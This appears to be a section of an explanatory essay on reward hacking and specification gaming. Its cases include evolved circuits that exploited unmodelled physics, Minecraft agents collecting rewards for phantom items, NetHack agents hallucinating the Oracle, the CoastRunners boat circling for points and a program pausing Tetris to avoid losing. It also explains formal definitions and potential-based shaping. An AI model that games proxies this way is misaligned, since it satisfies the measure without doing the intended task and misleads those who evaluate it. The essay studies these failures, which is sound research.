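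Testing in the real setting exposes tricks that work only in the artificial one, but an exploit can also survive this test because the real setting has the same flaw. The customer service model that withholds the rating link from angry customers would get good ratings from real customers too, as long as the company counts only the ratings it receives.

If a strategy's score drops when a feature of its environment is removed, the strategy depended on that feature, but the drop cannot show that the feature was a flaw. Somebody has to decide that before running the test. Legitimate strategies also depend on their environments, as a walking robot depends on gravity and Move 37 depends on the rules of Go. If Baker's team had stopped agents from pushing themselves along while off the ground, box surfing would have ended at once, but that would not settle the disagreement about whether the seekers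 were entitled to move that way.

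## Evolved circuits that used physics nobody had modelled

A tester can check a controller developed in a simulator by running it on a real robot. A circuit evolved on a real chip can't be checked this way, because it is in the real setting from the start. In two experiments by researchers at the University of Sussex, such circuits relied on physical effects that nobody had modelled. The circuit in one experiment did the job its designer had set, but some circuits in the other scored well without doing theirs.

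### Telling two tones apart without a clock

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson describes his search for a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Its output was supposed to be 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of small cells that software can rewire. Each cell computes a simple logical function and exchanges signals with its four neighbours. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's 64 by 64 grid of cells.

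An engineer would normally give such a circuit a clock (a steady pulse for timing the incoming wave) or a resistor and capacitor to filter the wave. Thompson provided neither. The cells respond within a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 0.1 or 1 milliseconds. The circuit therefore had to measure times far longer than its cells take to respond, which many people thought was impossible.

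Thompson left the design to a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. A string of 1,800 bits specified what all 100 cells did and how they were connected. The algorithm started with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the chip and scored the resulting circuit. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 from parents that it chose by rank. To breed a new string, it often spliced two parents together, and it changed 2.7 bits per string on average. Each evaluation took about five seconds, and the whole run took two to three weeks.

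To score a circuit, the equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured the average output voltage during each burst. The score, or "fitness", was essentially the difference between the two tones' average voltages. Either tone could have the higher average, and the best circuit switched which one did partway through the run.

Thompson had to close a loophole to make this work. The device that averaged the voltage responded slightly differently to the two tones, so a circuit that connected its input directly to its output could earn a small score. The search got stuck on such circuits, so he adjusted the weights of the two averages to make them score zero.

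The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one was mostly copying its input. By generation 2,550, the output had waveforms that Thompson says "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect apart from rare spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100.

The waveforms looked absurd because a logic gate is a group of transistors that amplifies very strongly. Digital designers follow rules that give each gate time to settle fully on or off, so they can ignore the voltages in between. The genetic algorithm had no such rules, and its circuits used whatever the transistors did when connected in loops.

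### Cells that no wire connected to the output

Thompson then ran a program to find which cells mattered. It picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and left it fixed if the score did not fall. This is much like a patch test on one component at a time. Together with some checking by eye, it reduced the circuit to 32 working cells. A few of these had no wired path to the circuit's output, yet the circuit performed worse when he fixed their values.

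Thompson's circuit is famous because some cells affected its behaviour without being connected to it. When Thompson held one of these cells in the top-left corner at a constant value, it caused only stray pulses or a short delay. Doing the same to one at the bottom right degraded the circuit severely, although that cell's output went nowhere and he had left in place the two active connections that passed through it. He suggested that the cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. Some retellings exaggerate these results and say that the circuit stopped working when anyone disabled the unconnected cells.

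He also tested the finished circuit at temperatures outside the range in which it had evolved. During evolution, the chip had stayed within about 5°C of 31°C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. When he heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones flickered to the wrong level for a small fraction of the time.

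When he loaded the circuit onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final generation came within 0.1% of a perfect score there. After 100 more generations of evolution in the new position, performance was perfect again.

Even a 7% loss matters, because a conventional digital design should lose nothing. In their survey *On Evolvable Hardware*, Gordon and Bentley explain that digital design rules exist partly so that manufacturers can guarantee a design will work on every chip of the same type, provided designers follow the rules and users keep the chip within its stated operating conditions.

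### A partial explanation

Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, spent months trying to explain the circuit and published their analysis in 1999. They reported that it performed worse on another chip of the same model. They also found that the output changed only when the input dropped from high to low. The output level depended on how long the input had just been high, which was about 500 microseconds for the slow tone and 50 for the fast one. The output settled at the correct level within 200 nanoseconds of the drop.

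It was unclear how the circuit could retain any trace of that time. According to their analysis, every loop in the circuit locked into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high. Several checks supported this. Power consumption returned to its resting level while the input was high, internal signals they routed to an outside pin showed no activity, and a detector they built on the chip to catch very short pulses caught none. Yet the circuit started up differently after a long pulse than after a short one, so something must have been changing while the input was high.

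They could not reproduce the effect in a digital simulation, even when they tried many different delays and stray capacitances (small, unintended stores of charge), or in a copy built from separate chips. They guessed that some unidentified stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged while the input was high.

They understood the rest of the circuit well, including how its later stages turned the different start-ups into a steady output. The unconnected cells were all on or next to the paths of signals whose timing was critical. Changing the delays of those signals in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

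This partial explanation helped address the worry that a strange circuit might work for months and then suddenly fail. Thompson and Layzell did not know what did the timing, but they considered such a failure very unlikely because the circuit returned to the same fixed state every time the input went high.

### Evolving circuits for more than one chip

Thompson regarded over-specialisation as the outstanding problem with his method. He proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. Jakobi's randomised simulations work on the same principle.

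Gordon and Bentley's survey reports that Thompson took the final generation from the tone experiment and continued its evolution on five chips. He kept the chips at the limits of a specified range of conditions, including temperature, power supply, electronic surroundings and position on the chip. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases, though the survey gives no figures for how robust the circuits were.

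In a later experiment, Thompson and Layzell again tested circuits under a range of conditions, but also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal that the circuits could use or ignore. The resulting circuit used the clock, and a digital simulation of it behaved exactly like the real one. The search arrived at a digital design although nobody had required one, perhaps because digital circuits are less sensitive to their surroundings or because a clock makes timing easy. The original experiment had neither the range of conditions nor the clock, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

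This line of research stalled when the manufacturer discontinued Thompson's chip, because the makers of later FPGAs kept the meaning of the configuration bits secret. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, revived it with a cheap modern chip whose configuration format others had reverse-engineered. When they wrote the paper, they had evolved an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal, but were still working on the tone experiment.

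This oscillator produced no output on two of three other chips of the same model, and on the third it ran at a completely different frequency, about 30 kHz. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero. The output returned to normal when the chip cooled.

Whitley and colleagues also tested something close to a control, an oscillator they designed by hand as a simple loop of cells with no clock. Its frequency varied from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz across four chips, a spread of about 6%. Chips of the same model evidently differ, but the hand-designed circuit worked on all four. The lack of a clock therefore doesn't by itself explain why the evolved oscillator failed on other chips.

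The evolved oscillator was not very good on its own chip either. Its score depended on how many voltage pulses a microcontroller counted in one second, and the best circuit reached the maximum score even though its pulses came at irregular intervals. When the team measured its frequency repeatedly, it missed the target by as much as 100 Hz.

### The oscillator that became a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which a score that failed to capture steady oscillation had already caused trouble. Layzell wanted a 25 kHz oscillator. Such circuits normally get their timing from a capacitor and a resistor, but large capacitors are difficult to build into a chip, so he provided no capacitors. Thompson's tone circuit had shown that stray properties of the components could set the timing instead.

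A genetic algorithm controlled a board of programmable switches that connected ten transistors. For signals above 60 Hz, the score was:

score = *a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|)

Here *a* is the output's strength, *f* is its average frequency over 20 readings, *f*min and *f*max are the lowest and highest of those readings, and *k* is a constant. The expression in the last brackets is largest when the average frequency is 25 kHz. The ratio rewards a steady frequency and equals 1 if all the readings are the same. A signal whose readings ranged from 24 to 26 kHz and averaged 25 would still earn 92% of the maximum for frequency.

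Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so when Layzell rewarded only oscillation, the search had no partial successes to select. He therefore included *a* in the score to reward any strong output, even noise. This was a shaping reward, like the one Popov's team gave their robot arm for grasping.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, with frequencies within 1% of the target and amplitudes of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were only about 10 to 50 millivolts and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. These circuits were apparently amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The score was based on 20 readings taken 100 microseconds apart, so they covered only 2 milliseconds, or about 50 cycles at 25 kHz. The stray signals were steady enough over that time to score well.

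To pick up radio waves, a circuit needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. According to Bird and Layzell, the metal tracks printed on the board served as the aerial, and an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms served as the input. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when somebody's hand came close, as one would expect with such a sensitive input. Bird and Layzell do not report turning off the computers, which would have been the obvious patch test. Their explanation is therefore an inference from how the circuits behaved, though a good one. They state it as fact in the abstract, but in the detailed account of the experiment they write that it "seems" to be what happened.

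Retellings have changed the story somewhat. In *Radio emerges from the electronic soup*, an article for *New Scientist*, Graham-Rowe (2002) wrote that a circuit had "stunned engineers by turning itself into a radio receiver". Half the runs produced the oscillator Layzell wanted, though the quotation suggests that the search produced a radio instead. The radio's output was too weak and unsteady to substitute for a 25 kHz oscillator. Amplifiers evolved because the score rewarded amplification.

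Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) says that even the designs that "play within the rules" were often impenetrable. Replacing the transistors in a typical circuit with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30%, and simulated versions did not oscillate at all. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Reloading the circuit made it work again, with the iron on or off, but only if the switches were set in the original order. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while connected to the oscilloscope he was using to measure them, because current flowed to ground through it.

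### The same freedom, different verdicts

The two experiments produced three kinds of circuit, all of which relied on physics that nobody had modelled.

| Circuit | What it relied on | What it did in its original conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Tone detector | an unexplained timing effect in the chip, possibly stray capacitance | told the tones apart correctly |
| Successful oscillators | stray properties of the switches and transistors, and sometimes disturbances in the power supply | oscillated within 1% of 25 kHz |
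| "Radios" | signals from nearby computers | gave a weak output of fluctuating frequency |

All three circuits relied on unforeseen physics, but that alone doesn't make them exploits, because the researchers wanted circuits to have this freedom and said so before they saw the results. In *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (1996), written for a workshop in October 1995, Thompson, Harvey and Husbands presented freedom from the usual design constraints as an advantage of artificial evolution, but warned that it had drawbacks. Layzell also had little basis for objecting to stray effects in general, since without capacitors he was depending on them for the timing.

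The result of the bug test depends on whose intentions count. The chip's manufacturer, Xilinx, meant the cells to behave as logic gates, and the tone detector worked only because they could also behave in other ways. By that standard, it exploited a flaw. Thompson, however, meant the cells to behave as silicon, with all its physical properties. His intentions seem more relevant because he set the task, but the usual wording of the test refers to the builders of the environment, and both he and Xilinx built this one.

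The tone detector and the radios differ more clearly in what they achieved. Thompson wanted a large, reliable difference in voltage between the two tones, and the unexplained physics produced one. Layzell wanted a steady oscillation, and the radio signals only looked like one for 2 milliseconds. The radios exploited a flaw in the score, which rewarded noise and sampled the output too briefly. A longer sample would probably have exposed them, with no need to forbid any physical effect.

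A claim that a circuit "did the job" still needs to specify the range of conditions. The tone detector worked on one part of one chip at roughly room temperature or a little above. That was enough for an experiment on what evolution could do with silicon, and Thompson wrote that "no more could reasonably be expected of it" than correct behaviour at the temperatures it had been exposed to. A company that wanted to sell thousands of identical tone detectors would have rejected the circuit as too fragile, but that doesn't imply the circuit cheated.

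The radios were a success for anyone who wanted to know whether evolution could produce a sensor that nobody had specified. Bird and Layzell argue that only one device before them had constructed a new kind of sensor in a way comparable to biological evolution. It was a dish of chemicals in which the cyberneticist Gordon Pask grew metal threads in 1958, and it learned to distinguish two sounds.

Layzell had asked for an oscillator, though, and his scoring shows that he had decided, before any radio appeared, that a circuit which merely picked up a signal from its surroundings should not count. A signal at or below 60 Hz earned nothing for its frequency, because British mains electricity alternates at 50 Hz and he wanted to be sure he was detecting oscillation and not mains hum. Mains hum was the only outside signal he thought of, so his scoring did not exclude signals from the computers.

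## Was the intended outcome achieved, or only the measured one?

The outcome test is to measure the intended outcome by some means other than the proxy. If the outcome didn't happen, a solution that scored well is an exploit. Layzell applied this test when he checked his "radios" with an oscilloscope instead of relying on their scores.

The tester doesn't need to know how the solution works. Layzell could have rejected the radios without finding out where their signals came from. But somebody has to state the intended outcome and find a second way to measure it. The test also passes a solution that gets the right result by unacceptable means, such as copying a correct answer from the grader's files.

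### Phantom crafting in Minecraft

In Minecraft, players gather materials and craft them into tools. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), OpenAI researchers trained a network to imitate people in about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. They gave shaping rewards for every item on the way, including 1 each for a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, and gave 8 for the diamond pickaxe.

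Dharna and colleagues report that some agents collected rewards for items they had not crafted. If a player clicks an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills, the item appears in the inventory anyway. The player uses up no materials and cannot use the item, but the reward program counted it as obtained. An agent that got a crafting table this way could not make a wooden pickaxe, because that takes a real table.

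The outcome test gives a clear result here, and it would have been easy to run. The game did not register a crafting event for a phantom item, so comparing the rewards with the game's crafting records would have shown the difference.

It is less clear how much harm the glitch did. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers suspected it was the main reason that agents trained directly from the general video model never learned even the prerequisites for a pickaxe. Yet *Video PreTraining (VPT)* reports that such agents mined iron ore, which requires a working stone pickaxe, and made furnaces, but never smelted the ore. The two accounts may describe different training runs. Phantom furnaces could also explain why the agents stopped there, though the paper attributes this to the model's very low initial chance of trying to smelt.

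Agents that had extra practice at imitating the first few minutes of human play did not adopt the glitch. They already knew how to make real tables, which led to more valuable items, so making a phantom table would have reduced their reward in the long run. These agents achieved the intended outcome, a diamond pickaxe, in 2.5% of attempts, with the same reward function that had produced the exploit in other agents.

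### The hallucinated Oracle

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play the dungeon game NetHack. In their hardest task, the agent received a reward of 50 for reaching the Oracle, a character several levels down. No earlier method had made real progress on this task without human demonstrations. The team added a reward based on a language model's preferences. The model read pairs of messages from the game and chose the more promising one, and a second network learned to predict its choices.

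The agents' measured success rate was 40% according to Dharna and colleagues, or about 30% according to the 2023 paper. When the researchers watched them play, they saw that the agents almost never left the first level. An agent would survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, then kill it and eat the corpse, which makes the player hallucinate and see monsters as other characters in the game. The agent then stayed close to a monster without attacking it until the monster looked like the Oracle. The program that judged success checked which character appeared to be next to the agent, so it counted the task as complete.

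Here too, a simple record of how deep the agent had gone would have been enough as a second measurement. Klissarov and colleagues also created a version of the task that counts success only when the agent is not hallucinating. Agents trained on that version still reached the Oracle, though less often. In another experiment, they kept the original success check but slightly reworded the instructions to the language model, and the resulting agents learned to go down the dungeon and find her.

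The verdict assumes that the intended outcome was to reach the Oracle. Dharna and colleagues write that the researchers chose this task because it seemed a good proxy for learning to play NetHack well. Judged by how well they played, the hallucinating agents did not fail completely. Surviving for thousands of turns and then sitting peacefully beside a hostile monster takes some skill, although much less than the researchers thought they had measured.

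### When a proxy could mislead

Both cases are easy to judge because the intended outcome plainly did not happen. Formal definitions are more useful when a solution achieves some of what the designer wanted. They compare the proxy with a "true reward", an imagined reward function that captures exactly what the designer wants. In these definitions, a "policy" is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and its "return" is the expected total reward from following it.

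The earliest formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a paper also published with "Gaming" in place of "Hacking" in its title. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

*J*proxy(π′) > *J*proxy(π) and *J*true(π′) < *J*true(π)

where *J* is the return. In words, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

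"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but is worth less to the owner (1 versus 2). If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner.

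The proxy looked safe when the robot's behavior was fixed, but it is hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot flips a coin each day and cleans the attic on heads and nothing on tails. Its proxy return and true return both average 0.5. A robot that always cleans the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. Switching from the kitchen to the coin flip therefore raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

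Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any stochastic policy, meaning that it can choose its actions with any probabilities, every pair of rewards is hackable except in two uninteresting cases. Either one of the rewards gives every policy the same return, or the two rewards rank all policies identically.

The reason is geometric. A policy's return is the sum of the rewards in each situation, multiplied by how often the policy gets there. Each reward function is therefore like a flat, tilted surface above the space of possible visit frequencies. If two surfaces tilt in different directions, some step goes up one and down the other. An agent that can make small changes to its action probabilities can nearly always take that step. Restricting the agent to policies that are already close to the best by the proxy doesn't prevent this, because there is still room for a small step.

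When the agent has only a finite list of policies to choose from, an interesting unhackable proxy always exists, provided that the policies' visit frequencies do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) introduced this condition to correct a theorem by Skalse and colleagues, which required only that at least two of the policies behave differently. That requirement is too weak because, with only two policies, a proxy that prefers either one must agree with the true reward completely or contradict it. The 2026 paper also extends the impossibility result to learned models of an environment, such as Ha and Schmidhuber's copy of Doom, but has no matching guarantee for finite lists there.

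This definition is limited as a test of solutions because it describes a pair of reward functions, and nearly every practical pair is hackable. The corrected reward function that Popov's team used still gave their robot arm credit for reaching and grasping, so it is almost certainly hackable, yet the arm stacked the bricks. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". They also concede that the definition counts harmless disagreements. For example, a dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change, which would be enormously valuable but earn no reward for dishwashing, and nobody needs to worry that training will produce this.

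One way to judge a single solution is to shrink the list to two policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this in one of its proofs, where the list contains only the optimised policy and a reference policy. The pair is hackable only if one policy has a higher proxy return and a lower true return than the other. This tests a particular solution, but the result depends on the reference policy.

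### Worse than a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make the reference policy part of the definition. They argue that designers usually choose a proxy with some ordinary range of behaviour in mind, and that the proxy works well within that range. Their definition has two conditions:

- The proxy has a positive correlation with the true reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces.
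- A policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

The correlation condition excludes rewards that nobody would call a proxy, such as a reward for the exact opposite of what the designer wanted. Training on that reward would produce terrible results, but it would be odd to say that the agent had hacked anything.

An invented example shows how the two conditions fit together. An agent moves among four situations.

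| Situation | Share of the reference policy's time | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.01 | 0 | 3 |

The reference policy earns an average true reward of 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70 and an average proxy reward of 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.03 = 0.53. The product of the two rewards averages 0.50, so their covariance is 0.50 − 0.70 × 0.53 = 0.129. Dividing this by both standard deviations (0.458 and 0.457) gives a correlation of about 0.62.

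By most standards that is a respectable proxy. The correlation would be 0.84 without situation D, but D has a limited effect because the reference policy is there only 1% of the time. An agent trained on the proxy will find D and stay there, earning a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of 0. This is reward hacking because the true reward is below 0.70.

Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in five simulated tasks. In one, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward depends on everyone's total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Self-driving cars optimised for average speed blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars trying to join it waited indefinitely.

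| Task | Proxy | True reward, reference policy | True reward after optimising the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | average speed | −2,280 | −57,380 |
| Pandemic policy | omits the political cost of some decisions | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing | puts the cost of insulin first | −72,600 | −599,000 |
| Chatbot training | a small model of human preferences | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Watering tomatoes | also pays for standing where all the plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 |

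The scales differ between rows, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. All five drops are large, so these are good illustrations but fairly easy cases for a definition.

Taken literally, the definition doesn't require the proxy reward to have gone up. But if training produces an agent that is worse than the reference policy by both measures, the agent hasn't exploited anything. An evaluator should therefore also check whether the proxy reward rose.

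### Finding the true reward

The biggest practical problem is that the true reward is usually unavailable. If designers could write it as a program, they would probably train on it. Laidlaw and colleagues could calculate it in most of their tasks because those tasks were simulations. For the chatbot, they used a larger model of human preferences as the true reward, but did not train on it because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too. The drop from 16.37 to 9.16 therefore reflects a difference between a weak proxy and a stronger one.

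Judging one solution is easier than training, however, because training needs a reward millions of times, while an evaluator may need to measure the outcome only once. The evaluator can therefore use slow or expensive methods, including having a person inspect the result. In Layzell's experiment, a person could not have checked every circuit with an oscilloscope, but checking the winners was easy.

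Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a result that gives some assurance without measuring the new policy's true reward at all. Let *r* be the correlation and let σ be the standard deviation of each reward under the reference policy. Then

(gain in true reward)/σtrue ≥ (1/*r*) × [(gain in proxy reward)/σproxy − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)]

χ² measures how differently the new policy spends its time compared with the reference policy. It is 1 less than the sum of the new policy's squared frequencies, each divided by the reference policy's matching frequency.

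In the invented example, suppose a new policy spends 45% of its time in A, 45% in B, 9% in C and 1% in D. Its proxy reward rises to 0.705, and χ² is only 0.22. The formula guarantees a true reward of at least 0.71, and the actual value is 0.90. For the agent that stays in D, χ² is 99, and the formula guarantees only that the true reward is above −1.1, which is uninformative because nothing in the example is worth less than 0.

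An evaluator would still have to judge a sample of ordinary behaviour to estimate *r*. The formula also does not apply to a policy that enters situations the reference policy never visits, and many disputed solutions are surprising because they enter such situations.

### Partial success and the choice of reference

An agent could also split its time, spending three-quarters of it in A and one-quarter in D. Its proxy reward would be 1.125 and its true reward 0.75. The agent clearly collects unearned reward in D, but its true reward is still higher than the reference policy's 0.70, so it is not reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

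That threshold makes sense for deciding whether to replace the old policy with the new one. It is less useful for judging whether a solution exploited a flaw, because part of the behaviour can be an exploit even if the whole is an improvement.

The verdict can also change with the reference policy, even when the solution stays the same.

| Reference policy's time in A, B, C, D | Its true reward | Correlation | Is the mixed solution (true reward 0.75) hacking? | Is staying in D hacking? |
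|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.29, 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.62 | no | yes |
| 0.45, 0.35, 0.19, 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.53 | yes | yes |
| 0.36, 0.27, 0.27, 0.10 | 0.63 | −0.06 | no | no |

With a slightly better reference policy, the mixed solution counts as a hack. In the last row, the reference policy already spends 10% of its time in D, which makes the correlation negative. The proxy then no longer counts as a proxy, so by definition no policy can hack it. An evaluator who used last year's agent as the reference, without noticing that it was already exploiting D, would conclude that this year's agent wasn't hacking even if it exploited D all the time.

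The definition has a similar gap in the case of the hallucinated Oracle. If the reference policy is one of the earlier agents, which never reached the Oracle, its true reward is always 0. That reward can't correlate with anything, and no later agent can do worse, so the definition excludes one of the clearest exploits on record. If the reference is instead a competent human player, who sometimes finds the Oracle, the hallucinating agents do worse and the definition counts their behavior as an exploit.

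For all-or-nothing goals, it seems better to drop the reference policy and ask whether the intended outcome happened. Graded goals, such as shorter commutes, need some baseline. Evaluators should at least choose it before they see the solution, because afterwards they could pick whichever baseline gives the answer they prefer.

### When the score is the whole goal

Sometimes there is no separate measure of the intended outcome. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2021 NetHack competition in which many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points. These agents made little progress towards the game's actual goal, which is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it back to the surface.

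If the intended outcome was to fetch the amulet, the campers satisfied only the proxy. But Klissarov and colleagues note that NetHack competitions have used the game's score to evaluate agents. For an entrant who wanted to do well in the competition, the score was the goal, so the proxy and the true reward were the same function. Hacking is then impossible under both formal definitions, because no policy can raise one reward and lower the other, and optimising the proxy cannot make the true reward worse.

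This is the right answer if the score was all that anyone wanted, but often nobody has said whether it was. The same doubt applies to the racing game CoastRunners, in which an agent circled for points instead of finishing the race. If the designer wrote down "finish the race" before training, the agent's behavior can be judged against that goal. But a designer who states the goal only after watching the boat circle may be remembering an intention or inventing one, and the outcome test offers no way to tell which.

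## Strategies within the rules that defeat the purpose

In CoastRunners and several similar cases, the game works as its makers intended and the system breaks no rule, yet most people would say the system missed the point of the game. Perhaps the clearest example is a program that paused Tetris just before losing and never unpaused it.

### The program that paused Tetris

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console. Murphy wrote the paper for a joke conference, but the program is real.

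Nobody gives the program the rules or the goal of a game. It reads only the console's memory, not the picture or sound. The memory has 2,048 bytes, each holding a number from 0 to 255. Murphy assumed that winning always raises some of these numbers, such as the score or the player's position. The program identifies which ones from a short recording of a person playing. For Super Mario Bros., Murphy recorded a little over a minute.

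A single byte is often not enough to measure progress. In Super Mario Bros., World 1-4 leads to World 2-1, so the second number falls although the player has advanced. The program therefore looks for lists of bytes and compares their values in dictionary order, where the second byte matters only if the first is unchanged, and so on. It builds each list at random, adding a byte only if the list as a whole still never goes down during the part of the recording it is using. Its objective combines many such lists, built from different parts of the recording, and gives more weight to those that rose most between the start and end of the whole recording.

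The program then plays on an emulator, software that imitates the console and can save and restore a game at any moment. It keeps 40 "futures", sequences of button presses up to about 13 seconds long, built largely from snippets of Murphy's own play. To choose its next move, it tries the first sixth of a second of each future, runs all 40 futures from there, and checks how much the objective rises. It commits to the opening with the best results, replaces the worst futures and repeats.

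The program worked well on Super Mario Bros., the game Murphy used to tune it, but it played Tetris terribly. Placing a piece earns a few points, which may be why the program piled pieces up without completing any lines. It pressed pause just before the next piece would have ended the game.

Murphy does not fully explain why the program paused Tetris when it was about to lose, but his remarks on another game, Bubble Bobble, explain most of it. He suggests that a paused game looks like modest progress because some bytes keep rising, such as the one that tracks the position in the music. The Tetris objective also seems to have included counters that rise with every frame. Losing probably resets many of the bytes that had gone up. The program could press pause because Murphy had pressed it in his recording to get through the menus. With the pile at the top of the screen, pausing was therefore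 the best move left, although a competent player would have cleared some lines long before.

In Bubble Bobble, the program used the same start button to its advantage. On its last life, it paused for about a thousand frames while it considered new possible futures, then resumed and quickly killed three monsters. Murphy wanted a solution to what he called the "start button problem", but he didn't feel good about just banning the button.

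### A boat race without a finish

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is the original account of the CoastRunners case. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than is possible by completing the course normally.

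Later accounts differ on where the reward came from. Krakovna and colleagues describe it as a shaping reward for hitting targets, which suggests that the researchers added it to encourage progress. But according to OpenAI, the game itself awards points for hitting targets and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers used the game's score because they assumed it would reflect the "informal goal" of finishing the race.

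Sources also disagree about the platform. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game and place it in the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard collection of Atari games for AI research. The 2016 post presents it as an experiment in Universe, OpenAI's software for training agents on ordinary programs through the screen, keyboard and mouse. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Universe* (2016), describes a platform with a thousand Flash games, which run in a web browser, and many of these used the on-screen score as the reward. The announcement mentions experiments on several racing Flash games, and CoastRunners was probably one of them. Universe also included the Atari collection separately, which may explain the mistake.

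The source of the reward affects the remedy. Researchers can add a shaping reward without changing which behaviour is best, but that method would not have helped with CoastRunners.

### Why a repeatable bonus can beat the finish

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a bicycle on a line of four positions with a goal at the end. Each ordinary step costs 1 point, and the step into the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each ordinary step in the right direction, so a step forward now earns 2 while a step back still costs 1. From the far end of the line, the two options are:

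Ride straight to the goal: 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106

Ride one step forward and one step back, *n* times: *n* × (2 − 1) = *n*

After 107 round trips, the second option has earned more, and the bicycle can continue forever. A time limit would not fix this, because the best plan would be to ride back and forth until the last possible moment and then collect the 100 points as well.

In a 1998 paper that Klassen quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but did not punish it for cycling away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

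The StarCraft agents that let enemy shields regrow had found a similar loop. According to *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), good control of soldiers in battle means dealing as much damage as possible while taking as little as possible, so damage was natural to reward. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the reward counted damage to an enemy's shield as well as its health. The shields of the Protoss, one of the game's races, slowly regrow. When the agents could eliminate a Protoss unit, they instead let it recover and then attacked it again.

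A later paper, *Shapley Machine* (2025), lists the benchmark's rewards as 10 points for each enemy defeated and 200 for winning the battle, on top of the reward for damage. If each recovery let the agents earn another 30 points (an invented figure), eight recoveries would earn them 240, more than the 210 for killing the last enemy and winning. As in the bicycle example, agents with enough time could collect these extra points and still win.

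### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add shaping rewards safely. The designer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds this reward for moving from *s* to *s*′:

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

The discount factor γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. When γ is 1, the agent gains points by moving to a situation with a higher potential and loses the same number by moving back, so a loop adds nothing. If the four positions in the bicycle example have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still earns 2 points, but a step back now loses 4. Each round trip loses 2 points, so the best plan is to ride to the goal.

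The proof uses the same cancellation. Over any sequence of moves, the potential the agent gains on arriving in a state is subtracted when it leaves, so only the starting potential remains. The shaping reward therefore lowers the long-run value of every action available in *s* by the same amount, Φ(*s*), which leaves the best action unchanged.

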